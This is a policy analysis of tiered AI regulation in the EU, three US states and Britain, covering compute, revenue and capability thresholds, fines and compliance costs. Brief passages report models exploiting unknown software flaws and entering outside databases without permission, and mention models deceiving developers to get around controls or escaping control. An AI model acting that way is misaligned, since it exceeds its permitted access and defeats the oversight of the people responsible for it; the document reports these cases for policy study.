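Both groups can now describe a high-risk system on a simplified form, which outside assessors must accept. Both can also scale their quality management to the size of the organisation, but it must still be rigorous enough for the system to comply. Small and medium-sized firms can simplify quality management further, an option once limited to firms with fewer than ten staff. Firms with partner or linked enterprises are excluded, so a start-up 30% owned by a large manufacturer would probably not qualify.

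The lower caps on fines may matter more to a founder. Under *Article 99* of the Act, a large company that breaks a rule on high-risk systems can in most cases be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small firm, the cap is whichever is lower, so one with €10 million in turnover could be fined at most €300,000 instead of €15 million. The Omnibus extends the lower cap to small mid-caps, except for banned practices. A small mid-cap with €100 million in turnover could therefore be fined at most €3 million for a fault in a high-risk system, but up to €35 million for selling a banned one.

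Smaller firms also get priority in *regulatory sandboxes*, where a developer tests a product under a regulator's supervision before selling it. Eguiluz and colleagues, two of whom work for the classified-advertising group Adevinta, argue that sandboxes give firms legal certainty, and note that participants who follow the agreed plan are safe from fines. That should help a start-up that cannot tell what a rule requires. But most start-ups will have to wait, because the Omnibus gave national governments until August 2027 to open their sandboxes, a year later than planned. The EU's AI Office may also open a sandbox, but only for the systems it supervises, which are mainly those built by the developer of the underlying model. A start-up adapting somebody else's model would usually need a national sandbox.

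The largest change in the Omnibus was a delay for everybody. High-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed fields. They will now begin on 2 December 2027 for those fields and on 2 August 2028 for safety components in products. The European Union said it delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready and compliance had proved more burdensome than expected.

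This delay gives a multinational as much extra time as a start-up, so it is not proportionate relief. It may even favour established firms. A company that puts a hiring system on the market before December 2027 can keep selling it without meeting the new duties unless it significantly changes the design. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) A rival that enters the market in 2028 must comply from its first sale, so it bears a cost the older firm has avoided, which is a barrier to entry in the strict sense. How much this matters depends on how soon the older firm has to redesign its product, which in AI could be within a year.

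### The three American state laws

The other two states based their laws on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It defines a *frontier developer* as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the European one. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. All revenue counts, including revenue unrelated to AI, such as grocery sales.

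All three laws cover only catastrophic risks, not everyday harms such as unfair hiring. A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model does this by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

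| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Revenue threshold for heavier duties | Over $500 million | $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Duties of every frontier developer | Short public report on each new model; incident reports | Short public report on each new model; incident reports | Short public report on each new model; incident reports |
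| Extra duties of large frontier developers | Public safety framework; summaries of risk assessments | As California, plus a disclosure statement and a fee | As California, plus a disclosure statement and a fee |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
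| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | In stages, January 2027 to January 2028 |

New York's version was once much stricter. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, written before the final amendments, lists penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but notes that the governor planned to cut them to $1 million and $3 million. The amended law has the lower figures, according to the encyclopaedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The governor signed it in March 2026, and its requirements for safety frameworks and model reports are now identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York still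 differs from California in its 72-hour deadline and in having a new office that can make rules, according to the client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that the office is in the Department of Financial Services, where privately held large developers must also file a statement of who owns them.

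Illinois is the only one of the three states to require audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor needs experience with people who understand frontier-model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the Act's requirements, the main one being to write and follow its own safety framework, so a company that follows a weak framework could pass.

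*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) also describes Illinois's whistleblower rules as going beyond California's, because large developers must let safety staff report dangers anonymously and receive monthly updates. But California's statute contains the same duty in nearly the same words. It goes further than the Illinois Act in one respect, by letting whistleblowers who win in court recover their lawyers' fees.

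Smaller frontier developers, those above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold, must publish the short report and disclose incidents. But the penalty clauses in California and Illinois cover only *large* frontier developers, so a smaller one that ignored these duties would face no civil penalty under those clauses. That leaves a developer whose model might help cause a catastrophe with a surprisingly weak incentive to comply. Perhaps legislators expected such firms to be too few to matter, or thought the duties were so light that nearly all would comply.

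### What California's first year has shown

The evidence from SB 53's first year mostly concerns the law's design, because the state has not yet published any figures on incidents. The first annual summary is due from January 2027.

In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law as a way to get evidence while AI changes too fast for detailed rules. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies then check the companies' claims. They call this "a critical first step", but think California needs a stronger system of outside evaluation and fuller reports of serious incidents. More than a year after the law passed, they still list which companies it should cover among the choices the state has to make. Some of the contributors have since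 joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives the incident reports, so they know the subject well, but some have a stake in it.

Incident reporting seems to be the clearest gap in SB 53. Singer and colleagues say that during the law's first year, models found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. Many such events may not count as a "critical safety incident" under the law. If a model breaks into a hospital's records but nobody is hurt and the damage is under $1 billion, the developer has to report it only if the model deceived the developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The state could therefore fail to learn of near misses, which are the events most likely to show that the tiers are in the wrong place.

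One covered company's account suggests that complying with SB 53 has not been hard. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic said that much of its compliance framework had evolved from practices it had followed for years. It praised the law for making these practices compulsory, so that companies could not quietly abandon them later. Since the other leading laboratories had similar frameworks, SB 53 probably added little cost for the top companies and changed their behaviour little. Anthropic's account also reveals very little about what the same duties would cost a firm that had never written a safety framework.

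AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definitions that set the tiers. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training a model that the law will cover them, how simple the test for coverage is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The final Act also keeps the draft's concern about smaller developers, in a finding that they may one day require new legislation.

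### Britain's approach

Britain still relies on its existing regulators, so a developer's duties depend on what it sells and to whom. For example, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates medical software, while the Information Commissioner's Office oversees the use of personal data. None of these regulators sorts developers by compute or revenue.

In the UK, sandboxes serve some of the purposes that tiers serve elsewhere. The Financial Conduct Authority opened one for financial firms in 2016, and the medicines regulator opened the AI Airlock for AI medical devices in 2024. A sandbox lets a regulator fit its requirements to a particular product without first deciding which class the product belongs to, but it can take only a limited number of firms at once.

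For frontier models there is no compulsory tier at all, and testing by the AI Security Institute remains voluntary.

### How many developers are in each top tier?

Nobody publishes an official list for all these laws, and many developers don't disclose their training compute, so any count is rough.

For Europe, the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions put the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP at more than 30 before the Omnibus became law, apparently using Epoch AI's data. Leading developers usually have several such models. At two or three each, 30 models would mean 10 to 15 developers. The number has probably risen since then, so a reasonable estimate for the end of 2026 is 10 to 25 developers.

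The American top tier is smaller. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, which suggests between three and eight developers. Nearly all of them probably pass the revenue test too, because training on that scale is expensive. The exceptions would be start-ups with a lot of funding but little revenue. The state laws can apply to developers anywhere in the world if people in the state can use their models, so a developer could not avoid the laws by moving its head office.

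These numbers will not stay small if the thresholds don't change. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If each developer had two or three models, 200 models would mean roughly 70 to 100 developers, although the revenue threshold would keep some of them out of the top tier; the equivalent number for Britain is zero.

### Three firms under the same laws

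Three hypothetical firms show how much the laws differ. The first has 20 staff and €3 million in turnover, and adapts an open-weight model to screen job applicants. The second is a start-up with $40 million in revenue that has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The third is a laboratory with $5 billion in revenue and a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. All three sell in Europe, Britain and the United States.

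| | European Union | California, New York and Illinois | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring firm | High-risk duties from December 2027, with relief for small firms | No frontier duties | Existing equality and data protection law |
| Start-up | Top tier for general-purpose models | No frontier duties | Voluntary testing |
| Laboratory | Top tier for general-purpose models | Top tier, with audits in Illinois | Voluntary testing |

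The hiring firm's duties are heaviest in Europe, where it must document its system, check it for bias and arrange for people to oversee it. It can use the simplified form and assess itself, and its largest possible fine for breaking these rules is 3% of turnover, or €90,000. If it starts selling before December 2027 and doesn't change the design, it can put off these duties. It probably won't count as the provider of a general-purpose model, because under the Commission's guidelines that label generally applies only to firms that retrain a model with more than a third of the original compute.

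The three state laws place almost no duties on the hiring firm, even if the original developer used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. California's definition depends on the compute the firm itself has used. New York's excludes companies that only build applications on other people's models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Illinois's wording is slightly less clear about firms that retrain a model, but the natural reading is the same. The firm's customers still have to obey anti-discrimination law, and employers in New York City need a yearly bias audit of hiring software.

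The laws differ most in how they treat the start-up. In Europe its model is three times over the threshold, so the start-up has to notify the Commission and either accept the duties for systemic risk or argue that its model shouldn't be classed as posing such risk. With 60 staff it would count as a small firm, but the lower caps on fines for small firms do not apply to providers of general-purpose models. The Act lets the Commission fine these providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this start-up 3% is $1.2 million, so the cap is €15 million, more than a third of its yearly revenue. The Commission must take proportionality into account and might impose far less, but a founder deciding whether to offer the model in Europe would still have to consider the maximum.

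In the United States, the same start-up has no duties under any of the three laws. If its next model used four times as much compute (1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP), the start-up would become a frontier developer and have to publish a short report on the model and disclose critical incidents. It would not need a safety framework or an audit until its revenue passed $500 million.

Only the laboratory is in the top tier on both sides of the Atlantic, and the reporting deadlines and penalties it faces vary by jurisdiction. If thieves stole its model on 1 March 2028 and someone was injured as a result, it would have to tell New York and Illinois within 72 hours of learning enough to believe this had happened, while California would allow it 15 days. A $1 million penalty equals about an hour and three quarters of the laboratory's revenue. The highest European fine, 3% of turnover, would be $150 million, or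 11 days of revenue. California and Illinois can also penalise the laboratory for breaking its own safety framework, which gives it a reason to promise less. In Britain, it could decline to let the AI Security Institute test the model.

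## Which measure should mark the line: compute, spending, revenue or capability?

No instrument measures a model's danger directly, so a tiered law has to use a measure that tends to rise with it. Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible measures into four types and match each type with an older law.

| Type of threshold | What it could count in AI | Example from another field |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Staff or revenue | US firms with at most 10 staff need not keep some records of workplace injuries |
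| Cost | Training compute, or money spent on training | US factories need an air-pollution permit above 100 or 250 tons a year, depending on their type |
| Model | Score on a test, such as finding software flaws | Children's products in the US may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead |
| Impact | Number of users | The EU's strictest rules for online platforms begin at 45 million monthly users |

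A legislature that follows the advice to match the threshold to the law's aim would count staff or revenue if it wants to spare start-ups, and would test a model for the relevant capability if it wants to prevent misuse. The advice is less helpful when a law has both aims, as most frontier AI laws do.

A developer also needs to know early whether it will cross the threshold, and somebody else needs to be able to check. New York City's law on hiring software left employers to decide whether it applied to them. A 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues looked at 391 employers and found published bias audits from only 18. Outsiders could not tell whether the others were exempt or breaking the law.

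### Training compute

The usual estimate of training compute for a language model is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, the fragments of words on which the model trains. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold of 10²⁵.

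A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP is no longer very expensive. Nvidia's H100 chip reaches four quadrillion operations a second only under ideal conditions. If it runs at a tenth of that speed, the training takes about 7 million chip-hours, or about a month on ten thousand chips. At a rental price of $2 to $3 per chip-hour, that costs $14 million to $21 million. Newer chips do more work per dollar, so the cost at the end of 2026 may be lower.

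Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, estimate that as much as 90% of a model's cost comes before the final training run, in experiments, failed attempts and data preparation. A developer whose final run cost $20 million may have spent $200 million altogether. Some start-ups can raise that much, so a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP doesn't separate large companies from new ones.

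Compute still has advantages. Developers estimate it when they budget for a training run, so they know before they start whether a law will apply to them. The methods for calculating it are fairly well established, and the companies that run the data centres may be able to confirm the total.

Compute is a much poorer guide to danger. A model trained on DNA sequences might need far less compute than a chatbot yet be more useful to someone designing a pathogen. A large video generator might cross the line yet help criminals only with forgery. Compute also doesn't indicate how many people use a model, or whether they can download it and remove its safeguards.

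The arithmetic also needs care, because many recent models are *sparse*, meaning that they use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Putting 37 billion in the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the European line. Using all 671 billion by mistake would give 6 × 10²⁵ and put the model in the top tier.

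### Why a fixed compute line drifts

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore separated the most advanced models from the rest fairly well while European legislators were negotiating the AI Act. Leading models now take roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. That is about 50 times as much as GPT-4.

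Developers have learned to get the same performance from less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that rate continued, a result that took 10²⁶ FLOP in January 2024 would have taken 3.5 × 10²⁵ a year later, and less than 10²⁵ by the spring of 2026. The uncertainty is large, because the paper's range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which would put the drop below 10²⁵ anywhere between the middle of 2025 and the end of 2027.

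These two trends make a fixed line both too broad and too narrow. As frontier models grow, the line covers more models that are ordinary by current standards. As training becomes more efficient, it also misses models with the capabilities that alarmed legislators when they set it. Legislators could raise the line to fix the first problem or lower it to fix the second, but neither change would fix both.

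California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, combined a compute threshold with a capability test. According to the online commentary *thoughts on sb 1047*, the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and also any model that its developer could expect to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The second test would have covered newcomers that reached this performance with less compute. But developers would have had to predict their models' performance and compare it with that of 2024 models, which is much harder than counting operations.

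Appenzeller and Perault doubt that regulators could update a compute threshold fast enough. They cite a 2023 proposal by the campaign group Pause AI to require government approval for models with more than 1 billion parameters, a threshold that almost every useful model had passed two years later. But the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, so the threshold was already four years out of date when Pause AI proposed it. The example is better evidence that a threshold can be badly chosen than that regulators couldn't keep a good one up to date. They could easily follow a simple rule, such as tripling the threshold every January.

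Deciding what to count is harder. Developers now do much of their training by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that score well. Suppose the model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP then generates 1.5 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on all of them. The training adds 9 × 10²³ FLOP, bringing the total to 9.9 × 10²⁴. Generating the attempts, at two operations per parameter per token, adds another 3 × 10²³ and brings the total to 1.02 × 10²⁵. The model then belongs in Europe's top tier only if generation counts as training.

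Developers can also improve a model's answers without more training by having it generate more text for each question. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write 1,000 tokens and a hundred times as much to write 100,000. The longer attempt may solve problems that the shorter one can't, but the model's training compute stays the same. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, causes a similar problem because most of the compute that made the small model capable went into the larger one.

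Bommasani and colleagues conclude that legislators should not use compute alone to set the threshold, and that it may work best as an easy first filter for finding developers who deserve a closer look. That seems right to me only in a limited sense, because the filter would miss any problems in models that fall below the threshold.

### Spending, and regulating the firm

Legislators could base the line on spending instead. SB 1047 also had a threshold of $100 million in training costs, but this measure is hard to apply when several developers have worked on the same model. Appenzeller and Perault ask what a developer has spent if it pays $10 million to fine-tune a model whose earlier training cost another company $40 million. They also describe a small model that DeepSeek made by distilling its own large model into one of Meta's. The distillation probably cost less than $1,000, but all the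 research behind both companies' models may have cost close to $1 billion.

A law could define whose spending counts, but either definition has a drawback. If developers count only their own spending, a cheap copy of a dangerous model falls below the line. If they must add what others spent on the models they build on, a start-up with a $1,000 training bill could be in the same tier as Meta.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, would avoid the problem by regulating the firm instead of the model. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), they propose that duties begin when a company's total yearly spending on AI research or computing passes a certain amount. The duties would often concern how the company works rather than the properties of one model. They would keep some rules for particular models and uses but give them less emphasis.

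It is easier to establish a company's yearly budget than to trace which models a given model was built from, and the budget doesn't change when developers move compute from training to run time. A law that applies to firms rather than models can also cover problems inside a laboratory before a release, such as weak protection against theft. And it leaves out people who merely adapt models. That matters because a draft statute by Ball treats anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the new version. Without a size condition, that definition could include a law firm that retrains an open-weight model on its old contracts.

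The weakness of spending as a measure is that it reflects a company's effort rather than the danger of its models. A carmaker might spend $1 billion a year on self-driving software and have no model that could help a terrorist, while a laboratory that distils other companies' models might spend $50 million and have one. Accounts can also understate spending, for example when an investor supplies computing at a discount or a parent company pays the researchers.

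### Revenue

Appenzeller and Perault prefer a revenue test, because a company with large sales can afford lawyers and auditors. Revenue is also easy to check, since companies already report it for tax. They admit that a low line, such as the $5 million in a Colorado proposal, would cover start-ups whose costs are still far above their income. They are more comfortable with a Texas proposal that set the line at $100 billion.

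In May 2025, a $100 billion line would have covered Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A law against catastrophic risk would not have achieved much if it left out two of the leading frontier developers.

Revenue is a good measure of a company's ability to pay, which is the main reason Appenzeller and Perault want to use it. They also argue that revenue reflects how people use AI, whereas compute reflects how developers build it. This is only partly true, because revenue shows that customers are paying for AI but not whether they use it to write birthday cards or screen job applicants.

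A revenue test misses any developer that has money but no sales. Reuters reported in September 2024 that Safe Superintelligence, a three-month-old company co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised $1 billion before it had a product. A company like that, or one that gives its models away, could train a frontier model without having any obligations under a revenue test.

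Bommasani and colleagues warn that the same test can catch large firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Counting only revenue from AI would help, but someone would have to decide how much of a search engine's advertising income comes from AI. Staff numbers are an even worse measure, because some of the most important AI developers employ few people relative to their influence.

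### Capability and reach

A capability test comes closest to measuring danger, but a developer learns its model's score only after training. Bommasani and colleagues point out that rules on training data are difficult to impose if a developer learns only after training that they apply to it. A start-up might spend $20 million on a model and then discover that it can't afford to comply with the rules that cover it.

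Test results can also be wrong. A model may score too high because its training data contained the answers, or too low because the tester did not know how to get its best work. In a hypothetical group of 200 models, 10 of them dangerous, a test that detects 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones would flag 9 dangerous models and 9 or 10 harmless ones. About half of the developers facing heavy duties would therefore have harmless models.

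Suppose a compute filter first reduces the 200 models to 30, including all 10 dangerous ones. The test now flags 9 dangerous models and only 1 harmless one, and the regulator runs 30 tests instead of 200. This is the best argument for using compute as a filter. But if distillation has put 3 of the dangerous models below the line, the regulator never tests them, so it would also need some power to require tests of smaller models that show signs of danger.

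The European Commission's power to put a smaller model in the top tier is of this kind. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to such a model, and the Commission can consider factors such as test results, the amount of training data and the number of users. The Act treats 10,000 registered business users in the EU as a sign of high impact. User numbers are useful for harms that grow with use, such as unfair decisions about benefits, but the developer of an open-weight model may not know how many people run it.

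Anthropic's proposals show how difficult it is to write capability into a statute. Its 2025 *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* defined frontier models by a combination of compute, computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending. The company's June 2026 framework leaves out test performance, at least for now.

### The dispute over Anthropic's 10²⁵ line

The June 2026 framework covers only developers that pass both its 10²⁵ FLOP line and one of two financial thresholds: $500 million in yearly AI revenue, adjusted for inflation, or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. The spending threshold covers well-funded laboratories that have no sales. Anthropic also wants a government agency to review these criteria at least once a year.

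On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks, an investor who had advised the Trump administration on AI, objected the next day in a post headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the opening of the post.

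Safety advocates attacked the same draft for being too weak. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the Commerce Department could block a model only if the risk was imminent and a federal court agreed. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the department could never set standards for the evaluators who check the models. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied to four criticisms, about state laws, blocking, the level of risk that justifies blocking, and updates, but none about the compute line. He promised to revise the wording on state laws.

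Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes, Sacks said that the proposed line was about 100 times below the leading models, and that smaller firms and independent developers would find the costs harder to bear than rich laboratories would.

Sacks is right about the factor of 100. Whether he is right about start-ups depends on whether the draft bill kept the framework's condition on revenue or spending, and the public evidence does not settle this. The accounts by Stanciuc, Hashim and TechSpot describe the bill's powers and procedures but not its test for who is covered. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, says that only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI would qualify, but it takes the test from the framework rather than from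 the bill. (Five is probably too few even so, since Amazon and Microsoft also spend heavily and train their own models.)

Anthropic's statements suggest that the condition survived. A spokesperson said that the bill "represents the proposals" in the framework, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Cimino called it a "translation of those ideas into legislative language", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). But Cimino also said that the draft left some things out, and conceded that its wording on state laws needed to match the framework better. Hashim also quotes a passage that uses the term "frontier developer", which in California's law means a developer above the compute line, whatever its revenue. The draft probably kept the condition, but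 the clause itself is needed to confirm this.

A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP alone would cover a start-up with a model of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, $40 million in revenue and a research budget of $150 million, and Sacks's complaint would then be fair. The framework would place no obligations on that start-up or on any independent developer. Its compute condition would mainly exclude rich companies that don't train large models.

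Sacks did write "eventually", though, and he could turn out to be right in two ways even if the condition is in the bill. First, inflation adjustment does not keep up with a fast-growing industry. A company with $50 million in AI revenue that triples its sales every year passes $500 million in the third year. Second, the framework doesn't specify whose compute counts. If a company that fine-tunes somebody else's 10²⁵ model counts as developing a model that requires 10²⁵ FLOP, then a successful maker of coding or legal software could become a covered developer without ever training a model from scratch. One sentence limiting the count to a company's own compute would remove most of this danger, although it would also make it easier for companies that distill other models to avoid coverage.

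Raising the line to 10²⁶ FLOP would answer Sacks's objection more directly and match the state laws. It would reduce safety little among the richest companies, because their best models are well above that line. But it would no longer cover a wealthy company with an efficient model trained on, say, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and such companies become more likely as compute requirements fall.

### What happens just below a line

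If a threshold imposes all its duties at once, firms may stay small to avoid crossing it, as Bradford warned. The best evidence comes from France, where for many years a firm that hired its fiftieth employee had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with staff, and follow a special procedure for large redundancies.

Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied this rule in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. They found a bulge in the number of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. More than twice as many manufacturers had 49 employees as had 50. Without the rule, the number of firms should fall smoothly as size increases.

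They then built a model in which better managers run larger firms, and estimated that the rule would have to cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour to produce that pattern. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP if wages could not fall much to compensate, and 1.3% if they could. Those totals depend heavily on the French labour market and leave out the rule's benefits to workers, so they are of little use for estimating the effects of AI rules. The bulge is more relevant, although some of it may exist only on paper, because firms have a reason to under-report their staff.

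*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), by Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and Van Reenen, examined whether the same rule discouraged invention. It found that the share of firms filing patents dropped just below the threshold. Firms usually innovate more when their export markets suddenly grow for reasons outside their control, but those just below 50 employees responded much less, presumably because growth would have pushed them over the line. The paper's model implies that the rule reduced innovation in France by 5% to 6%. The loss was in small improvements rather than breakthroughs, since a firm with a radical invention expects to grow far past 50 employees anyway.

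A revenue line for AI would probably cause less bunching than this. Suppose the duties that apply above $500 million in revenue cost a firm $5 million a year, and the firm keeps 20 cents of every extra dollar in sales. A firm at $499 million would need $25 million in extra sales to cover the duties, so it has a reason to hold back only if it expects to stay below about $524 million. If it were growing 50% a year, it would pass that level in about six weeks.

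A compute line is easier to dodge. If the line is 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10²⁵ can use slightly fewer tokens and finish at 9.9 × 10²⁴ with almost no loss in quality. The model would then escape the heavier duties, although it is about as dangerous as one just above the line, and the public would lose the protection those duties provide. This is another reason to avoid using compute alone to decide who owes the heaviest duties.

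Legislators can reduce the sudden jump in costs at the line by phasing in the duties. If the $5 million cost were split into five steps of $1 million, a firm would need only $5 million in extra sales to pay for each step. However, the law would be more complicated, with five thresholds instead of one.

Averaging revenue over three years also helps. A firm with revenues of $300 million, $450 million and $700 million in successive years has a three-year average of $483 million, so it would have another year to prepare. France went further in a 2019 law, under which a firm crosses many of the staff thresholds only after exceeding them for five consecutive calendar years. That delay is reasonable for profit-sharing but far too long for a dangerous model, which can cause harm within a week. Averaging therefore suits tests of a firm's ability to pay but not tests of its model's capabilities.

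Periodic review can keep a threshold from becoming outdated, but it does not remove the sudden jump in obligations for developers who cross it. It can also create uncertainty if the threshold changes while a developer is training a model. A regulator could avoid this uncertainty by announcing the threshold each autumn and applying it only to training runs that begin the following year.

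## How heavily do compliance costs fall on small developers?

A small developer has little reason to worry about crossing a threshold if the duties it triggers are cheap to meet. The developer's compliance costs have seven main parts, some of which grow with the firm while others hardly change.

| Cost | Example | How it grows |
|---|---|---|
| Legal classification | A lawyer works out whether a product is high-risk | Mostly fixed for each product |
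| Documentation | Staff describe the training data and the system's limits | Mostly fixed for each product |
| Testing | Experts try to make the system fail | Grows with the number and capability of models |
| Audit | An outsider inspects the firm's records | Partly fixed, partly grows with the firm's complexity |
| Staff | Someone keeps the firm's procedures up to date | Fixed until one person can't do it all |
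| Delay | The firm pays salaries while it waits to launch | Grows with the payroll |
| Legal uncertainty | The firm prepares too much, or drops the product | Hard to predict |

Delay and uncertainty are easy to overlook because they don't appear on a bill. A start-up that has $1.5 million in the bank and spends $250,000 a month can survive for six months without income. A three-month delay uses up half of that time, whereas a large company facing the same delay loses some sales.

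Most laws impose both fixed costs and costs that grow with a company's size. For example, rules might cost every developer $1 million a year plus 0.1% of its revenue.

| Revenue | Fixed part | Part that grows | Total | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $1 million | $5,000 | $1.005 million | 20.1% |
| $500 million | $1 million | $0.5 million | $1.5 million | 0.3% |
| $50 billion | $1 million | $50 million | $51 million | 0.102% |

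The largest firm pays about 51 times as much as the smallest, but only about 1/200 as much as a share of revenue. Nearly all of the drop in that share is between the first two rows. A fixed cost of this size is a serious problem for a firm with $5 million in revenue, but it gives a $50 billion company almost no advantage over a $500 million one.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed fixed cost of $1 million. If the fixed cost were $20,000, the smallest firm would pay only 0.5% of its revenue. Anyone who argues that compliance costs severely burden small developers therefore needs evidence of how large the fixed cost is.

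### Where the 17% figure comes from

People who argue that AI rules are expensive often say that the EU AI Act adds 17% to costs. The figure comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), written for the European Commission before it proposed the Act.

One estimate of compliance costs is based on an average AI product that costs €170,000 to develop. It assumes that staff would need 343 hours a year to meet five requirements, on training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. At €32 an hour, that time costs €10,977. Adding €500 for data, €5,000 for security tests and €12,800 for a fifth of an employee's time brings the total to €29,277, or 17.2% of the development cost.

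The 17% therefore compares a yearly compliance cost with the one-off cost of developing one product, not with the firm's revenue. It also assumes that the firm does none of the required work already. After allowing for existing good practice, Renda and colleagues expected the figure to be 11% by 2025.

Both numbers behind the 17% are uncertain. Most of the experts at the researchers' workshop thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. Doubling the rate for those 343 hours would raise the percentage to 24%. The €170,000 is based on price ranges published by two technology firms, according to *The AI Act* (Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues, 2022), a study by the consultancy Intellera.

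Ben Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* made the 17% figure famous. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the Act. CEPS, the Brussels research institute that led the original study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that he had probably applied the 17% to all European spending on AI. Most of the costs fall only on high-risk systems, which Renda and colleagues assumed were 10% of the total. On that assumption, the average burden across all AI spending is 1.7%, or 1.1% after allowing for what companies already do.

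CEPS's correction is right for the European economy as a whole, but it doesn't lower the estimate for a start-up whose only product ranks job applicants. That product is high-risk, so the firm's compliance costs would still equal somewhere between 11% and 17% of its development costs, if the estimates are sound.

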